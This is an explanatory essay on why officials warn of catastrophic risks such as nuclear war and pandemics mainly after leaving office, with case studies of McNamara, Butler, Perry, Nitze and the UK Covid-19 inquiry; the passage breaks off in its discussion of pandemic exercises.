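# Why officials voice catastrophic risk concerns only after leaving power

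## What does it mean to say that officials warn only after leaving office?

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used "retirement syndrome" to mean criticism of a policy by the people who made it, once they are no longer responsible for it. The columnist James Carroll explained the term in a February column carried by Common Dreams (2007). He wrote that powerful Americans had long built up the machinery of war while in office, then warned the public about it when they left. His examples included President Dwight Eisenhower; Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary during the Vietnam War; and General George Lee Butler, who had commanded America's strategic nuclear forces. He also included three former cabinet secretaries and a former senator who had called for a world without nuclear weapons a month before the column.

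The phrase was in print by March of the previous year, when Carroll (2006), in the *Boston Globe*, credited it to Lifton and extended it to civilians as far back as Henry Stimson, the secretary of war when the United States bombed Hiroshima. *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), an interview from the year before Lifton's death, covers his work with Hiroshima survivors in the 1960s, which left him wanting to understand the people who had built the bomb and argued for its use. The word "syndrome" can mislead because it suggests a condition with a known cause, whereas the phrase, as Carroll reports it, only describes a pattern.

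Carroll welcomed the conversions but regretted their timing. He wrote that it would be much better "if such wisdom came to them when they could act upon it". The complaint is that officials warn of a danger in a policy more bluntly after they lose power over it, when they can no longer use that power to reduce the danger. This complaint combines a factual claim with a reproach. We can check the factual claim by comparing what an official said before and after leaving. The reproach also requires that the official could have done something about the danger while in the job and had some reason to see it.

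"After leaving office" also needs some slack. Eisenhower gave his famous warning about the arms industry's influence three days before his presidency ended. Admiral Hyman Rickover, the pioneer of the US Navy's nuclear fleet, told Congress one Thursday in January 1982 that the world would probably destroy itself in a nuclear war, and was due to retire that Sunday, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sink the Pentagon, Rickover says*. Both men were still serving officials, meaning people who hold public office or command: ministers, heads of agencies, senior civil servants, generals. Neither had time left to change much. The complaint is really about the power to act, and the leaving date is a convenient stand-in for it. (People who run or work in AI companies may have a good deal of power over AI, but they hold no public office, so the term leaves them out.)

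### The dangers in question

Carroll's complaint covers more than catastrophic risk, which here means a risk of harm to a large share of a population or more. His 2007 column begins with Colin Powell's regrets about the invasion of Iraq, which was a disaster for many people but does not meet that definition. Nuclear war, a severe pandemic and loss of control over AI all do. In *The Gift of Time*, the writer Jonathan Schell (1998) estimated that a dozen nuclear weapons on the dozen largest cities of the United States, Russia or China would kill tens of millions of people. The world had some 35,000 nuclear weapons when he wrote. It had about 12,500 in February 2026, according to The Nation (2026), and Russia and the United States owned 87 percent of them.

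Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. No first use is a state's promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. Nuclear abolition is the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Loss of control over AI means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them.

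A retired official's warning about nuclear weapons can mean different things. A general who asks for a no-first-use policy can still believe in deterrence, so his request need not contradict much of what he did in command. A call for abolition goes much further because it gives up nuclear deterrence altogether. A general can also say he is frightened of nuclear war without wanting any change in policy.

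### Different assumptions behind the same complaint

People who make the complaint mostly agree on the pattern. They assume quite different things about what lies behind it.

In August 2016 Tom Engelhardt, who edits the website TomDispatch, called retirement syndrome his own "private term" in an introduction carried by Common Dreams. He did not mention Lifton. Engelhardt asked why Eisenhower had waited until his criticism no longer had a president's power behind it, and said he had seen almost nothing written about the forms the syndrome can take. He also guessed that the retirees' doubts "must have been long brewing", which implies that they knew and kept quiet, whereas Carroll's wish that wisdom had come sooner implies that they did not yet know.

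The retired Pakistani general Jehangir Karamat opened *Dangers of Complacency* with the criticism that soldiers become wise only in retirement, and replied, "This is true." He explained that serving officers are pursuing careers and carrying out policies, and rarely have time for creative thought. Policies also gain momentum and lobbies, until changing course looks like admitting a mistake. If lack of time explains an officer's silence, he never considered the question while serving, so his later warning implies neither a hidden doubt nor a change of mind.

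The complaint that officials warn only after leaving office is familiar enough to work as a joke. After General Norton Schwartz, then the head of the US Air Force, rejected a proposal to scrap America's land-based nuclear missiles, Time observed that he still had several months before retirement in which to "change his tune". Anyone who wants to fix the problem needs to know why generals do this, which the joke doesn't explain.

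### Four kinds of case

Suppose a former defence minister publishes an article saying that missiles on high alert could start a nuclear war by mistake, but never said so in public during three years in office. At least four different sequences of events could have led to the article.

One possibility is private dissent, in which the official held the concern in office but voiced it only in confidence. In her second month, the minister wrote to the prime minister proposing to take the missiles off alert. She lost the argument in a closed meeting, and the following week she defended the existing policy in parliament.

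Another case is inside action, where the official acted on the concern through the job but did not campaign on it publicly. Here the minister funded better warning radars, added a second check before any launch order and opened a direct line to his counterpart in the rival country. He made no speeches about the risk, but he had been worried about it since his first budget, before he wrote his article.

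A later change of mind is a case in which the official became concerned only after leaving office. The minister studied the alert policy carefully, judged it safe, and told her staff the same thing she told the newspapers. Two years after leaving, she read a history of false alarms and decided she had been wrong.

An official may also never have examined the risk closely while in office. For example, a minister might sign the annual paper on missile alert while busy with a pensions dispute and a late aircraft contract, and first think hard about the subject when a foundation invites him to join a panel on it. People may be prone to neglect nuclear danger in this way. In a conversation about the war in Ukraine, Carroll and Lifton discussed what Lifton called psychic numbing, a diminished capacity or inclination to feel. Lifton thought the mind shies away from destruction on such a scale.

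A single career can mix these. A minister might ignore the subject for two years and object in private during the third. Changes of mind can also be slow. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, George Lee Butler says that his views evolved without an epiphany, which leaves open how much they changed while he was still serving.

Some officials are harder to classify under this scheme. In the same conversation with Lifton, Carroll suggested that the people who look after nuclear arsenals understand the dangers better than anyone, and may uphold the system anyway because they see getting rid of the weapons as the more immediate threat. If such an official retires and writes an article calling for abolition, she has feared nuclear war all along but has changed her mind about the remedy. If the article is about the remedy, her case counts as a later change of mind. Officials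 therefore have to be classified by the particular concern they voice, and "worried about nuclear war" is usually too loose a description of it.

### Why the kind matters

What would have helped depends on whether the official objected in private or never examined the risk while in office. A protected channel, a formal way to object without losing one's job, might have helped a minister who lost the argument in a closed meeting, or at least the staff who agreed with her. James Doyle, for example, a nuclear policy specialist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, lost his job after publishing a case for abolishing nuclear weapons, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons lab employee fired after publishing scathing critique* (2014). A protected channel would not have helped a minister who signed the paper without reading it, because he had no objection to raise. Someone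 needed to make him examine the risk, perhaps through a compulsory briefing or an exercise in which he had to decide whether to launch.

A minister who changes her mind after leaving office might have done so sooner if a well-informed critic had reached her while she was in the post. If an official worked on the risk privately while in office, there may be nothing to fix, although the public hears about the danger late and cannot judge whether that work was enough.

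The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation, exit (leaving it) and voice (objecting). A retired official's warning is voice after exit. Often the exit itself was not a protest, because governments lose elections and generals reach the age limit, so nobody at the time had reason to ask what was wrong. Private dissent is also voice, but only insiders hear it.

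Preference falsification is Timur Kuran's term for publicly stating, under social pressure, a view that differs from one's private view. The minister who attacked the alert policy behind closed doors and then praised it in parliament was falsifying her preference if she praised it for fear of what her colleagues would think. Saying nothing would not strictly have counted. An official who never formed a view has no preference to falsify, which is one reason to be careful with Engelhardt's assumption that officials had doubts all along.

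### What would count as evidence

The newspaper article looks the same in all four histories, so telling them apart requires other evidence. Documents from the time, private advice, the date of the first public statement, and the official's conduct in office are worth checking.

| Kind of case | Documents from the time | Private advice | First public statement | Conduct in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
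| Private dissent | Letters or minutes that record the objection | Argues for a change of policy | Often soon after leaving, with the same arguments as the old letters | Carries out the policy despite objecting |
| Inside action | Orders, budgets and reviews aimed at the danger | Proposes practical steps | Continues the theme of the earlier work | Changes the policy or its safeguards |
| Later change of mind | Reasoned support for the policy | Matches what the official says in public | Follows a new event or argument, sometimes by years | Carries out the policy with conviction |
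| Lack of attention | Routine papers, with no questions or comments | None on the subject | Follows a prompt from outside | Leaves the matter to staff |

None of this evidence settles a case alone. An official who carries out a policy could disagree with it, believe in it or be protecting a pension. An early public statement suggests that the official held the view before retiring, but a late one may only mean that the book took a long time to write. Missing documents are especially hard to interpret. Governments keep nuclear papers secret for decades, and people often voice their most serious objections in person, so an empty file is consistent with both inattention and unrecorded dissent.

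Recollections deserve less weight than any of the four, and some deserve less than others. Retired officials have a strong incentive to remember having had doubts, because such a memory is flattering and hard to disprove. A claim of private dissent therefore needs a letter, a minute or a witness from the period to count for much. An official's admission that they hadn't thought about the matter is somewhat easier to believe, because it is embarrassing.

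An official who changes position after leaving office may be responding to intervening events, so the dates alone show little. During the cold war, as Schell recounts, the standard case against abolishing nuclear weapons was that disarmament required inspection and was therefore impossible, because the closed Soviet state would never permit it. The Soviet collapse in 1991 removed that obstacle. A planner who accepted the argument in 1985 and called for abolition in 1996 may have applied the same standard to different facts, and might have reached the same conclusion while still serving. Comparing him with colleagues who stayed in office can help test this. If their views changed in the same way over the same years, even if only in their private papers, retirement may explain why the planner spoke, but it does not explain why he changed his mind.

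## What did retired nuclear officials say, and what had they thought in office?

Robert McNamara was secretary of defense for seven years under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and later said that he had privately rejected a central part of the nuclear policy he was defending. If that is true, he is the clearest example of private dissent among the retired officials who have warned of nuclear war. Documents support some of his account, but we have only his word for the most important part.

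### Robert McNamara

McNamara took office in January 1961 with no expertise in defence. Kennedy had campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but within about a month McNamara found that the United States was ahead, with some 6,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's about 300. He then went through the war plan in Omaha, at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, a 1986 interview, he recalled his "shock and amazement" that every option in the plan meant launching the whole force. Eisenhower had appointed a committee of senior officers to study what would follow. In a report that existed in only one copy, they found no situation in which NATO could start a nuclear war without destroying the Soviet Union, Western Europe and the United States.

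NATO's strategy at the time was massive retaliation, an all-out nuclear reply to even a small Soviet attack. In the spring of 1962 McNamara asked NATO ministers in Athens to replace it with flexible response. Under that strategy, NATO would meet a conventional attack with conventional forces and use nuclear weapons only if those forces were close to defeat. The ministers argued for five years and then accepted a weaker version.

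That November McNamara also advised Kennedy against a first-strike force, one that could destroy so much of the Soviet arsenal that the surviving weapons could not do unacceptable damage in reply. He thought such a force was impossible and would not have wanted it anyway. The head of Strategic Air Command had wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles and the Air Force asked for 3,000, but McNamara recommended 1,000. Carl Kaysen, on the White House staff, thought about 400 would be enough, and McNamara later conceded that Kaysen may well have been right.

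McNamara did all of this inside government, and the evidence for it does not depend entirely on his memory. In the 1980s, when he could no longer recall the events, a visitor showed him the November memo, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

His claim of private dissent goes further. Flexible response still allowed NATO to use nuclear weapons first, as a last resort, but McNamara said in the interview that he had told Kennedy (in 1962, he believed) and Johnson (perhaps in 1964) never to use them first under any circumstances. *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDemark, 1995) repeats the claim and adds that McNamara believed both presidents had accepted the advice, and that none of the three could discuss it publicly because it contradicted established NATO policy.

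This explanation is partly reasonable, since allies who learned that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first might have stopped trusting its protection. But the strategy McNamara himself proposed to the allies at Athens also included first use, so if he advised Kennedy against it that year, he was contradicting his own proposal. He was still speaking for the alliance's policy in December 1963, when he gave NATO ministers a top secret briefing on American nuclear weapons and reaffirmed the American commitment under Johnson (Coleman, *Robert McNamara's Report to NATO in December 1963*).

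A White House tape from May 1963 is harder to reconcile with his account. Kennedy and his advisers were discussing what to do if China attacked India again. According to the Taipei Times (2005), which reported on the tape when the Kennedy library released it, McNamara said that defending India against a large Chinese attack would require nuclear weapons, and that using them would be better than sending large numbers of American soldiers. China did not test its first nuclear weapon until 1964, so he was talking about first use. Asked about the conversation in 2005, McNamara could not remember it but said the report was "probably correct".

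The tape and McNamara's later accounts can be reconciled. Stephen Cohen, a South Asia specialist at the Brookings Institution, suggested that Kennedy's aides may have mentioned nuclear weapons to make the commitment to India seem too great a burden. McNamara may also have been thinking of war with the Soviet Union when he gave his advice on first use, although he insisted in both accounts that he gave it without qualification. Still, he gave those accounts more than twenty years after the 1963 tape.

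McNamara's first article on the subject is also hard to reconcile with his claim that he had urged no first use on two presidents twenty years earlier. In the spring of 1982, less than a year after he left the presidency of the World Bank, he and three other former officials asked NATO to study a policy of no first use. The others were McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson; George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow; and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union. Bundy and McNamara sent President Reagan an advance copy, which survives in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021). The four wrote that each of them separately had "been coming to hold new views", so a reader in 1982 would have concluded that McNamara had changed his mind. If his claim is true, his view wasn't new. Perhaps the four settled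 on a sentence that fitted most of them, or perhaps McNamara was still keeping the presidents' confidence.

His version has one piece of indirect support. At some point Johnson and his advisers approved instructions telling commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government papers, calls this an implicit no-first-use policy and notes that all the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to it. So Johnson may well have been open to the kind of advice McNamara described, but the instructions don't show that McNamara gave it.

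McNamara became blunter with time. In his 1983 article *Military role of nuclear weapons*, he argued that nuclear weapons were useless except to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. A critic in The New York Review of Books remarked that he "was not always such a firm believer" in that idea. In *Apocalypse Soon* (2005), he called American nuclear policy "immoral, illegal, militarily unnecessary, and dreadfully dangerous". He objected that a president might have 20 minutes to decide whether to launch, and he wanted to eliminate all or nearly all nuclear weapons. But he still supported deterrence, writing that the United States must be able to absorb a first strike and retaliate for as long as it faced a nuclear-armed adversary.

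McNamara probably dissented privately on first use while in office, but he is the main source for this, and both presidents were dead when he described their conversations. He seems to have changed his mind later about eliminating nuclear weapons, since he never claimed to have favoured it in the 1960s.

### Lee Butler

General George Lee Butler was the Joint Staff's director of strategic plans from 1989 and took over Strategic Air Command in January 1991. In 1992 he became the first head of Strategic Command, which replaced Strategic Air Command and also took responsibility for the Navy's nuclear missiles. He retired in February 1994.

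Butler had worked on nuclear policy for most of his career without seeing the whole war plan. By his account, his doubts deepened over the years, but he could not tell whether the system was flawed or he didn't know enough about it. When he gained access to the plan, he found 12,500 targets and decided to examine every one. Within three months he was convinced that the plan was grotesque and irresponsible. The planners had counted only blast damage, leaving out fire and radiation. He also took part in a monthly exercise in which a caller standing in for the White House told him that the country was under attack and asked what he recommended.

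Before 1991 Butler was interested in the danger, but secrecy stopped even a senior officer with policy responsibilities from examining the plan, so lack of attention does not describe his case well. A compulsory briefing would have helped him only if someone had been willing to show him the targets.

Butler began pressing for cuts before he reached Omaha. In 1989 he attended a briefing at which officials from the Department of Energy, which makes American warheads, presented a plan to double production capacity at a cost of billions of dollars. Butler told them that the military would halve its requirements. According to the Center for Public Integrity, which drew on his memoir, nobody spoke and the meeting soon ended. Two years later he summoned the heads of the big defence contractors and told them it was time to shrink the nuclear business. He told the directors of the weapons laboratories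 the same.

Butler says that while in command he cancelled every strategic modernisation programme under his authority, worth $40 billion in all, and cut the number of targets from 12,500 to 3,000. He also recommended taking the bombers off alert and closing his own command.

Other people confirm much of Butler's account. *Nuclear Alert After the Cold War* (Arkin and Norris, 1993) dates President George H. W. Bush's announcement that bombers would come off alert to 27 September 1991. Franklin Miller, a senior Pentagon official who investigated the war plan himself, wrote in a chapter of Butler's memoir that the targeting was incoherent and full of errors, and that the officers in charge of it had blocked civilian attempts to examine it. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, was astonished by the number of weapons aimed at the area around Moscow. It is harder to establish how much Butler himself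 contributed to the cuts, because the cold war was ending and Bush and Cheney supported reductions. The $40 billion and the final target count are Butler's own figures.

Butler concluded from the war plan that deterrence itself was unrealistic, while Miller concluded that the plan's faults needed fixing. Miller says that he and others fixed several of them, and he still supports a substantial arsenal for deterrence. He also defends leaving fire and radiation out of the calculations, arguing that there was never enough reliable data to measure them. Butler considers Miller a close friend, so we can't attribute their disagreement to ignorance or bad faith. Close knowledge of the war plan was evidently not enough to turn a person against nuclear weapons.

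Butler began his public campaign in October 1996. In *General Lee Butler's address to The State of the World Forum*, Butler (1996) told a conference in San Francisco that he had decided on retiring not to speak publicly about national security, and was reluctantly breaking that resolution. Two months later, at the National Press Club in Washington, he called for the elimination of nuclear weapons and described how his views had changed since he was a "staunch advocate of nuclear deterrence". In that speech, *Statement by US General Butler 12/4/96* (1996), he said he had left active duty confident that the will to eliminate the weapons was in place. He was then alarmed to see large forces still on alert, plans with thousands of aimpoints, and new arguments for using nuclear weapons against chemical or biological attack. He later also mentioned France's return to nuclear testing.

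His accounts differ on when he became an abolitionist. In the later one, he says that with more time in command he would have worked to cut the number of targets to zero. In his 1996 speeches, he said that the end of the Cold War had given him hope of escaping the nuclear threat, and that this hope became, over time, a conviction that the weapons had to be abolished. The 1996 version is easier to believe because he gave it sooner after the events and because a slower conversion is less flattering to him.

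Butler is therefore a strong example of an official who acted from the inside, and he probably changed his mind about abolition later. While in office, he told contractors, laboratory directors and government officials what he thought in person, but not in public.

Other former heads of Strategic Air Command disagreed with Butler. *Nuclear Abolition*, a 1998 rebuttal of Butler in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes one of them, the retired general Russell Dougherty, who found the thought of a disarmed United States facing a nuclear-armed rogue state "terrifying". The magazine argued that deterrence had worked in the Cuban missile crisis and perhaps against Iraq in 1991, when Saddam Hussein did not use his biological weapons. It added that people would still know how to build nuclear weapons after any agreement to destroy them. Butler answered that "the family of civilized nations" would respond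 almost automatically to a state that cheated, but the magazine pointed out that many of those nations had just declined to support the United States and Britain against Iraq.

### William Perry

William Perry, defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, says he feared nuclear war long before he had any say over policy. In *How a US defense secretary came to support the abolition of nuclear* (Perry, 2020), he recalls leading a small technical team during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The team reported to Kennedy each day on how close the Soviet missiles in Cuba were to being ready, and Perry went into the analysis centre every morning believing it would be his last day on Earth.

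Perry's next scare came while he was the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, a post he took in 1977. An officer at the missile warning centre woke him at three in the morning to say that the computers showed 200 missiles on their way from the Soviet Union. The officer had already worked out that the computers were wrong and wanted help finding the fault, but he had alerted the White House before he realised this. Perry writes that the president came within minutes of having to decide whether to launch. He concluded from Cuba and the false alarm that nuclear war was most likely to start through a blunder, whereas both governments were preparing for a surprise attack.

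As secretary, Perry made lowering nuclear dangers his highest priority. He used the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. He says the United States and Russia dismantled 8,000 nuclear weapons during his three years in office, half of them American and half Russian. He met the Russian defence minister more than a dozen times and worked with him on removing weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. He also negotiated an agreement to turn uranium from Soviet warheads into fuel for American power stations.

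Carroll's 2007 column, carried by Common Dreams, is less favourable to Perry. Perry presided over the Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, which kept a large arsenal as a "hedge" against future threats from Russia. "The threats never came, but the nukes remained," Carroll wrote. Perry does not mention the review in his 2020 article. Butler had made a similar complaint in 1996. He said the hedge signalled distrust to Russia just when the two countries needed to build trust, and fixed forces at levels suited to the cold war.

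Both descriptions of Perry can be true, because a government with tens of thousands of warheads can dismantle thousands and still keep more than it needs.

Carroll's remark that the threats never came is out of date, since Russia has invaded Ukraine and Vladimir Putin has openly threatened to use nuclear weapons. A defender of the 1994 review could say that the hedge was meant for exactly this. Perry and Butler would reply that American policy helped produce the hostility. Perry lists NATO's expansion, the withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences, and the war in Iraq. That argument is about what caused Russian behaviour, which the review could not have settled in 1994.

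Perry acted on accidents and leftover Soviet weapons while in office. Other people can verify the dismantling, but his early fears and the lessons he drew from them come from his own recollection decades later. He changed his position on abolition after leaving. He writes that when he left office in 1997, he thought the hostility of the cold war was over and its arsenals were disappearing. He and Butler both say that they left their posts satisfied and spoke up because of what their successors did. If they sincerely believed that the danger was receding, they were not suppressing a warning while in office.

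### The article of January 2007

On 4 January 2007 Perry joined two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and the former senator Sam Nunn in calling for a world without nuclear weapons. Their article in the *Wall Street Journal* grew out of a conference at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, on the twentieth anniversary of the Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had nearly agreed on complete nuclear disarmament. The four accepted that deterrence had served its purpose in the cold war. They argued that relying on it was becoming more dangerous and less effective as nuclear weapons spread to more states and perhaps to terrorists, whom threats of retaliation might not deter.

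They wanted the United States to revive Reagan and Gorbachev's goal and pursue it with other governments through practical steps. These included longer warning times for deployed weapons, deep cuts in every arsenal, ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, better security for nuclear material and an end to producing it for weapons. They did not ask the United States to disarm alone. Perry says worsening relations with Russia prompted the article, while Cortright, a peace researcher at the University of Notre Dame, puts more weight on Perry's worry that more governments and terrorists could get nuclear weapons.

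The four men's records differ more than Cortright suggests when he describes them all as having spent their careers "justifying and building" nuclear weapons. Shultz was secretary of state at Reykjavik, where the talks broke down because Reagan would not accept limits on his missile defence programme. According to Carroll, who cites Shultz's memoir, Reagan passed Shultz a note that read "Am I wrong?" and Shultz whispered back that he was right. Carroll takes this as opposition to abolition, but it was at least as much support for missile defence, and Shultz had gone to Iceland with a president who wanted both. Cortright sees Shultz's later campaign as an attempt to finish what Reagan had started. On that reading, Shultz was already working towards abolition from inside government in 1986, and the 2007 article continued that work. The evidence for what he privately thought is thin, though,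 because the account of the whisper is his own.

Kissinger's views changed more. Carroll credits his 1957 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, with supplying the intellectual case for possessing the bomb. Kissinger was national security adviser and then secretary of state between 1969 and 1977. Even while he was in office, according to the article in the Reagan Library folder, the Nixon administration had "rather quietly" questioned whether America's nuclear protection of Europe would stay credible in the long run. Kissinger set out that doubt openly in Brussels in 1979, two years after leaving office.

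Kissinger had therefore already voiced in public a doubt he had earlier kept quiet. Officials who shared that doubt argued for new American missiles in Europe, to make the nuclear threat more believable, rather than for disarmament. Kissinger changed his mind about abolition later, and nothing suggests that he privately favoured it while he was in government.

Nunn was a senator, while the others served in the executive branch. In 1986 he objected to the near-deal at Reykjavik, and Carroll quotes him calling it an "embarrassing example of American ineptitude". His later support for abolishing every country's nuclear weapons therefore reversed a position he had taken publicly in office. But he did act on the danger from Soviet weapons while in office. He co-wrote the law behind the Nunn-Lugar programme, and Perry credits him with full support in carrying it out against many obstacles.

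### Eisenhower, Rickover and Nitze

Carroll's reproach fits part of Eisenhower's record. His government treated nuclear weapons as an ordinary part of its military planning and crisis diplomacy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. Yet he had recognised in the 1950s that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone, according to the 1982 article, and he appointed the committee whose findings later alarmed McNamara. He studied the danger in secret while continuing to build nuclear weapons. The passage on the "military-industrial complex" in his farewell address shows that he was worried about the arms build-up, but it was mainly about political influence rather than nuclear war, and it is little evidence of whether he had come to doubt deterrence.

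In 1982, Admiral Rickover told Congress that nuclear-powered warships were a necessary evil and that he would sink them all. His testimony is closer to a confession than a claim to have dissented, because he also said that he had built the fleet for the country's safety. He seems to have thought the ships both necessary and dreadful. Without letters or private advice from his decades in the Navy, we can't say how long he had felt that way, so it's best to leave him unclassified.

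Paul Nitze worked on nuclear policy, in and out of government, from Truman's presidency to Reagan's. In 1999, aged 92, he wrote in *The New York Times* that he saw "no compelling reason" for the United States to keep its nuclear weapons, even if it gave them up alone, because accurate conventional weapons could now replace them. That went further than the four men would go in 2007. Part of his argument was old, though Carroll presents it as a denunciation of everything Nitze had stood for. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* records that in 1961 Nitze's subordinates at the Pentagon pushed for a policy of meeting Soviet provocations at first without nuclear weapons. He had wanted to rely less on nuclear weapons when conventional forces could replace them, and by 1999 he thought conventional forces could replace them completely. His conclusion was new, so his case counts as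 a later change of mind, though technology and the Soviet collapse account for much of the change.

### Officials outside the United States

The day after Butler's speech at the National Press Club, 61 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries issued a statement that, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Over 60 retired military leaders call for nuclear weapons abolition* (1996), aimed at the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. Field Marshal Michael Carver, who headed Britain's armed forces in the mid-1970s, was among them. He had argued publicly against Britain's independent nuclear force since the early 1980s. Without papers from the 1970s showing what he thought when he was advising ministers, he could have dissented privately in office or changed his mind later.

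Lord Mountbatten, who retired as head of the British armed forces in 1965, said in a 1979 speech in Strasbourg that the nuclear arms race had no military purpose. A 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books cited him and Lord Zuckerman as critics of NATO's plan to answer a conventional attack with battlefield nuclear weapons. Solly Zuckerman had raised his doubts while he was still chief scientific adviser to the defence ministry, in a January 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article that questioned whether anyone could fight a controlled war with such weapons. Because he held the concern in office and voiced it in public, he fits none of the four kinds. He also advised Mountbatten, who could have heard the same argument from him, so lack of attention is an unlikely explanation for Mountbatten's silence.

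The signatories of the 1996 statement also included 17 retired senior Soviet officers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Allies in the Bid To Ban Nuclear Arms*. The Nuclear Weapon Archive names two prominent Russians, Boris Gromov, who had commanded Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Alexander Lebed, whom President Boris Yeltsin had dismissed as his security chief about two months before he signed. That left little time for Lebed's views to change, so private dissent while in office would explain his signing, but he was also an ambitious politician who had just broken with the president. The appeal, as the Archive describes it, was for "near elimination", with arsenals cut to the lowest levels that inspectors could verify. A general could sign that and still believe in deterrence with a much smaller force.

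Leaders of countries without nuclear weapons have rarely waited until they left office to voice concern about them. The Elders are a group of former presidents, prime ministers and international officials. Their *Nuclear Weapons Policy Position Paper* calls for abolition, and several members had worked for disarmament while in power. In 1998, as president of South Africa, Nelson Mandela asked the United Nations General Assembly to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons. Elbegdorj Tsakhia, as president of Mongolia, sought international recognition of his country's nuclear-weapon-free status. Both men could say what they thought without contradicting their own government's defence policy, which a serving American or British minister could not have done.

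Even in the nuclear powers, some of the retired leaders who signed such appeals had already supported abolition in office. Cerniello (1998) reports that 117 civilian leaders from 46 nations, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Jimmy Carter, called for the elimination of nuclear weapons in February 1998. Gorbachev had proposed the same thing while he led the Soviet Union, and Carter had named it as his ultimate goal in his January 1977 inaugural address.

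## What did former officials say about pandemics, and what had they known in office?

Much of what we know about retired nuclear officials comes from their own memories, often decades later. The evidence on pandemics was gathered sooner after the events. In June 2023 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, questioned the people who had been responsible for Britain's preparations in the decade before Covid-19. They testified under oath or affirmation, and lawyers showed them minutes, briefings and risk registers from their time in office.

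The witnesses included David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, and two of his ministers, George Osborne and Oliver Letwin. Jeremy Hunt and Matt Hancock, successive health secretaries, also testified, as did Sally Davies, the chief medical officer for England. The five politicians said they had believed the country was ready, not that they had known it was unprepared and kept quiet.

### Oliver Letwin

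Letwin was Minister for Government Policy from 2010 to 2016, and in 2011 he took on resilience, the government's work on preparing for civil emergencies. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that resilience was a relatively small part of a very broad job. He spent much of his time holding together Cameron's coalition with the Liberal Democrats, which lasted until 2015, and checking that departments were carrying out its programme. He came to resilience almost by accident, when fuel-tanker drivers threatened to strike and he discovered that the government was not properly prepared to keep petrol stations supplied. He began to wonder what else it had missed.

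He decided to review the other big risks one by one, and suggested starting with pandemic influenza because it was near the top of the government's risk register for both likelihood and impact. His officials told him that would be a mistake because he would be duplicating existing work. They said the chief scientist and the chief medical officer were already giving it a great deal of attention, and the Department of Health was responsible for it and planned a full exercise. They advised him to look at electricity, telecoms and other infrastructure, which people had investigated much less.

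Letwin took the advice. He spent hours at a time questioning the people who ran the electricity grid, the ports and the telephone networks, and left a junior minister, Chloe Smith, to hold shorter meetings with the Department of Health. Letwin (2023) adds in *Witness Statement of Rt Hon Sir Oliver Letwin* that he checked from time to time with the chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer, who both confirmed that Britain was as well prepared for an influenza pandemic as any country.

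The minister's officials were describing how much attention pandemics had received, and nearly all of it had gone to influenza. His rule of looking where nobody else is looking, though sensible for someone short of time, therefore failed here.

Letwin told the inquiry that a minister can always reject such advice, and that it was "a matter of lasting regret" that he had not. He doubted that he would have improved the influenza plans much, but thought he might have asked whether the country could also prepare, for a tiny amount of money, for some less likely disease.

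Smith did ask something close to that. A January 2013 memo records that she questioned whether the stockpiles of medical countermeasures offered protection against pandemics other than influenza. Letwin, who received accounts of her meetings, recalled a consensus among the health bodies that the matter was "under control", a phrase he now finds ludicrous. A cabinet minister who kept asking might have got further than a junior minister did in a single meeting, but he might also have got the same answer, so it is hard to know how much difference Letwin's closer attention would have made.

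His book *Apocalypse How?*, published in 2020, is about a different disaster, the failure of the electricity grid and the communications that depend on it. The inquiry's lawyer read him a passage in which he argues that governments should plan for worst cases "without worrying in the least about how likely these are to occur". At the inquiry, he applied the same argument to disease. He said scientists had probably been right that influenza was the most likely cause of a pandemic, but planners should have considered the impact of any dangerous virus, because they would need tests, contact tracing, protective equipment and vaccines whichever virus arrived.

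Letwin's book came out after he left government, but on the grid it continued work he had begun in office, where he spent a good part of his last two years on how people would communicate if the grid failed. He gave pandemics little attention. His job and his opinions about bureaucracy were the same throughout, and the difference came largely from a piece of advice about how to spend his time.

### What the exercises had shown

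Some people in government had thought about a disease like Covid-19. Davies, who was chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, learned about SARS on a visit to Hong Kong and asked unofficially whether Britain should review its readiness for the disease. She remembers being told, "Oh, no, it won't come here". After a trip to South Korea, she asked for an exercise on MERS. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused, like Covid-19, by coronaviruses.

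In February 2016, health officials met in London for Exercise Alice, where they talked through an imagined MERS outbreak in England. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 19 June 2023* (2023) lists several of the exercise's recommendations. Officials were to plan how to expand antibody testing, compare quarantine with self-isolation, including for people without symptoms, and write a paper on how South Korea had handled its outbreak. The participants also discussed stockpiling protective equipment, but that never became a recommendation.

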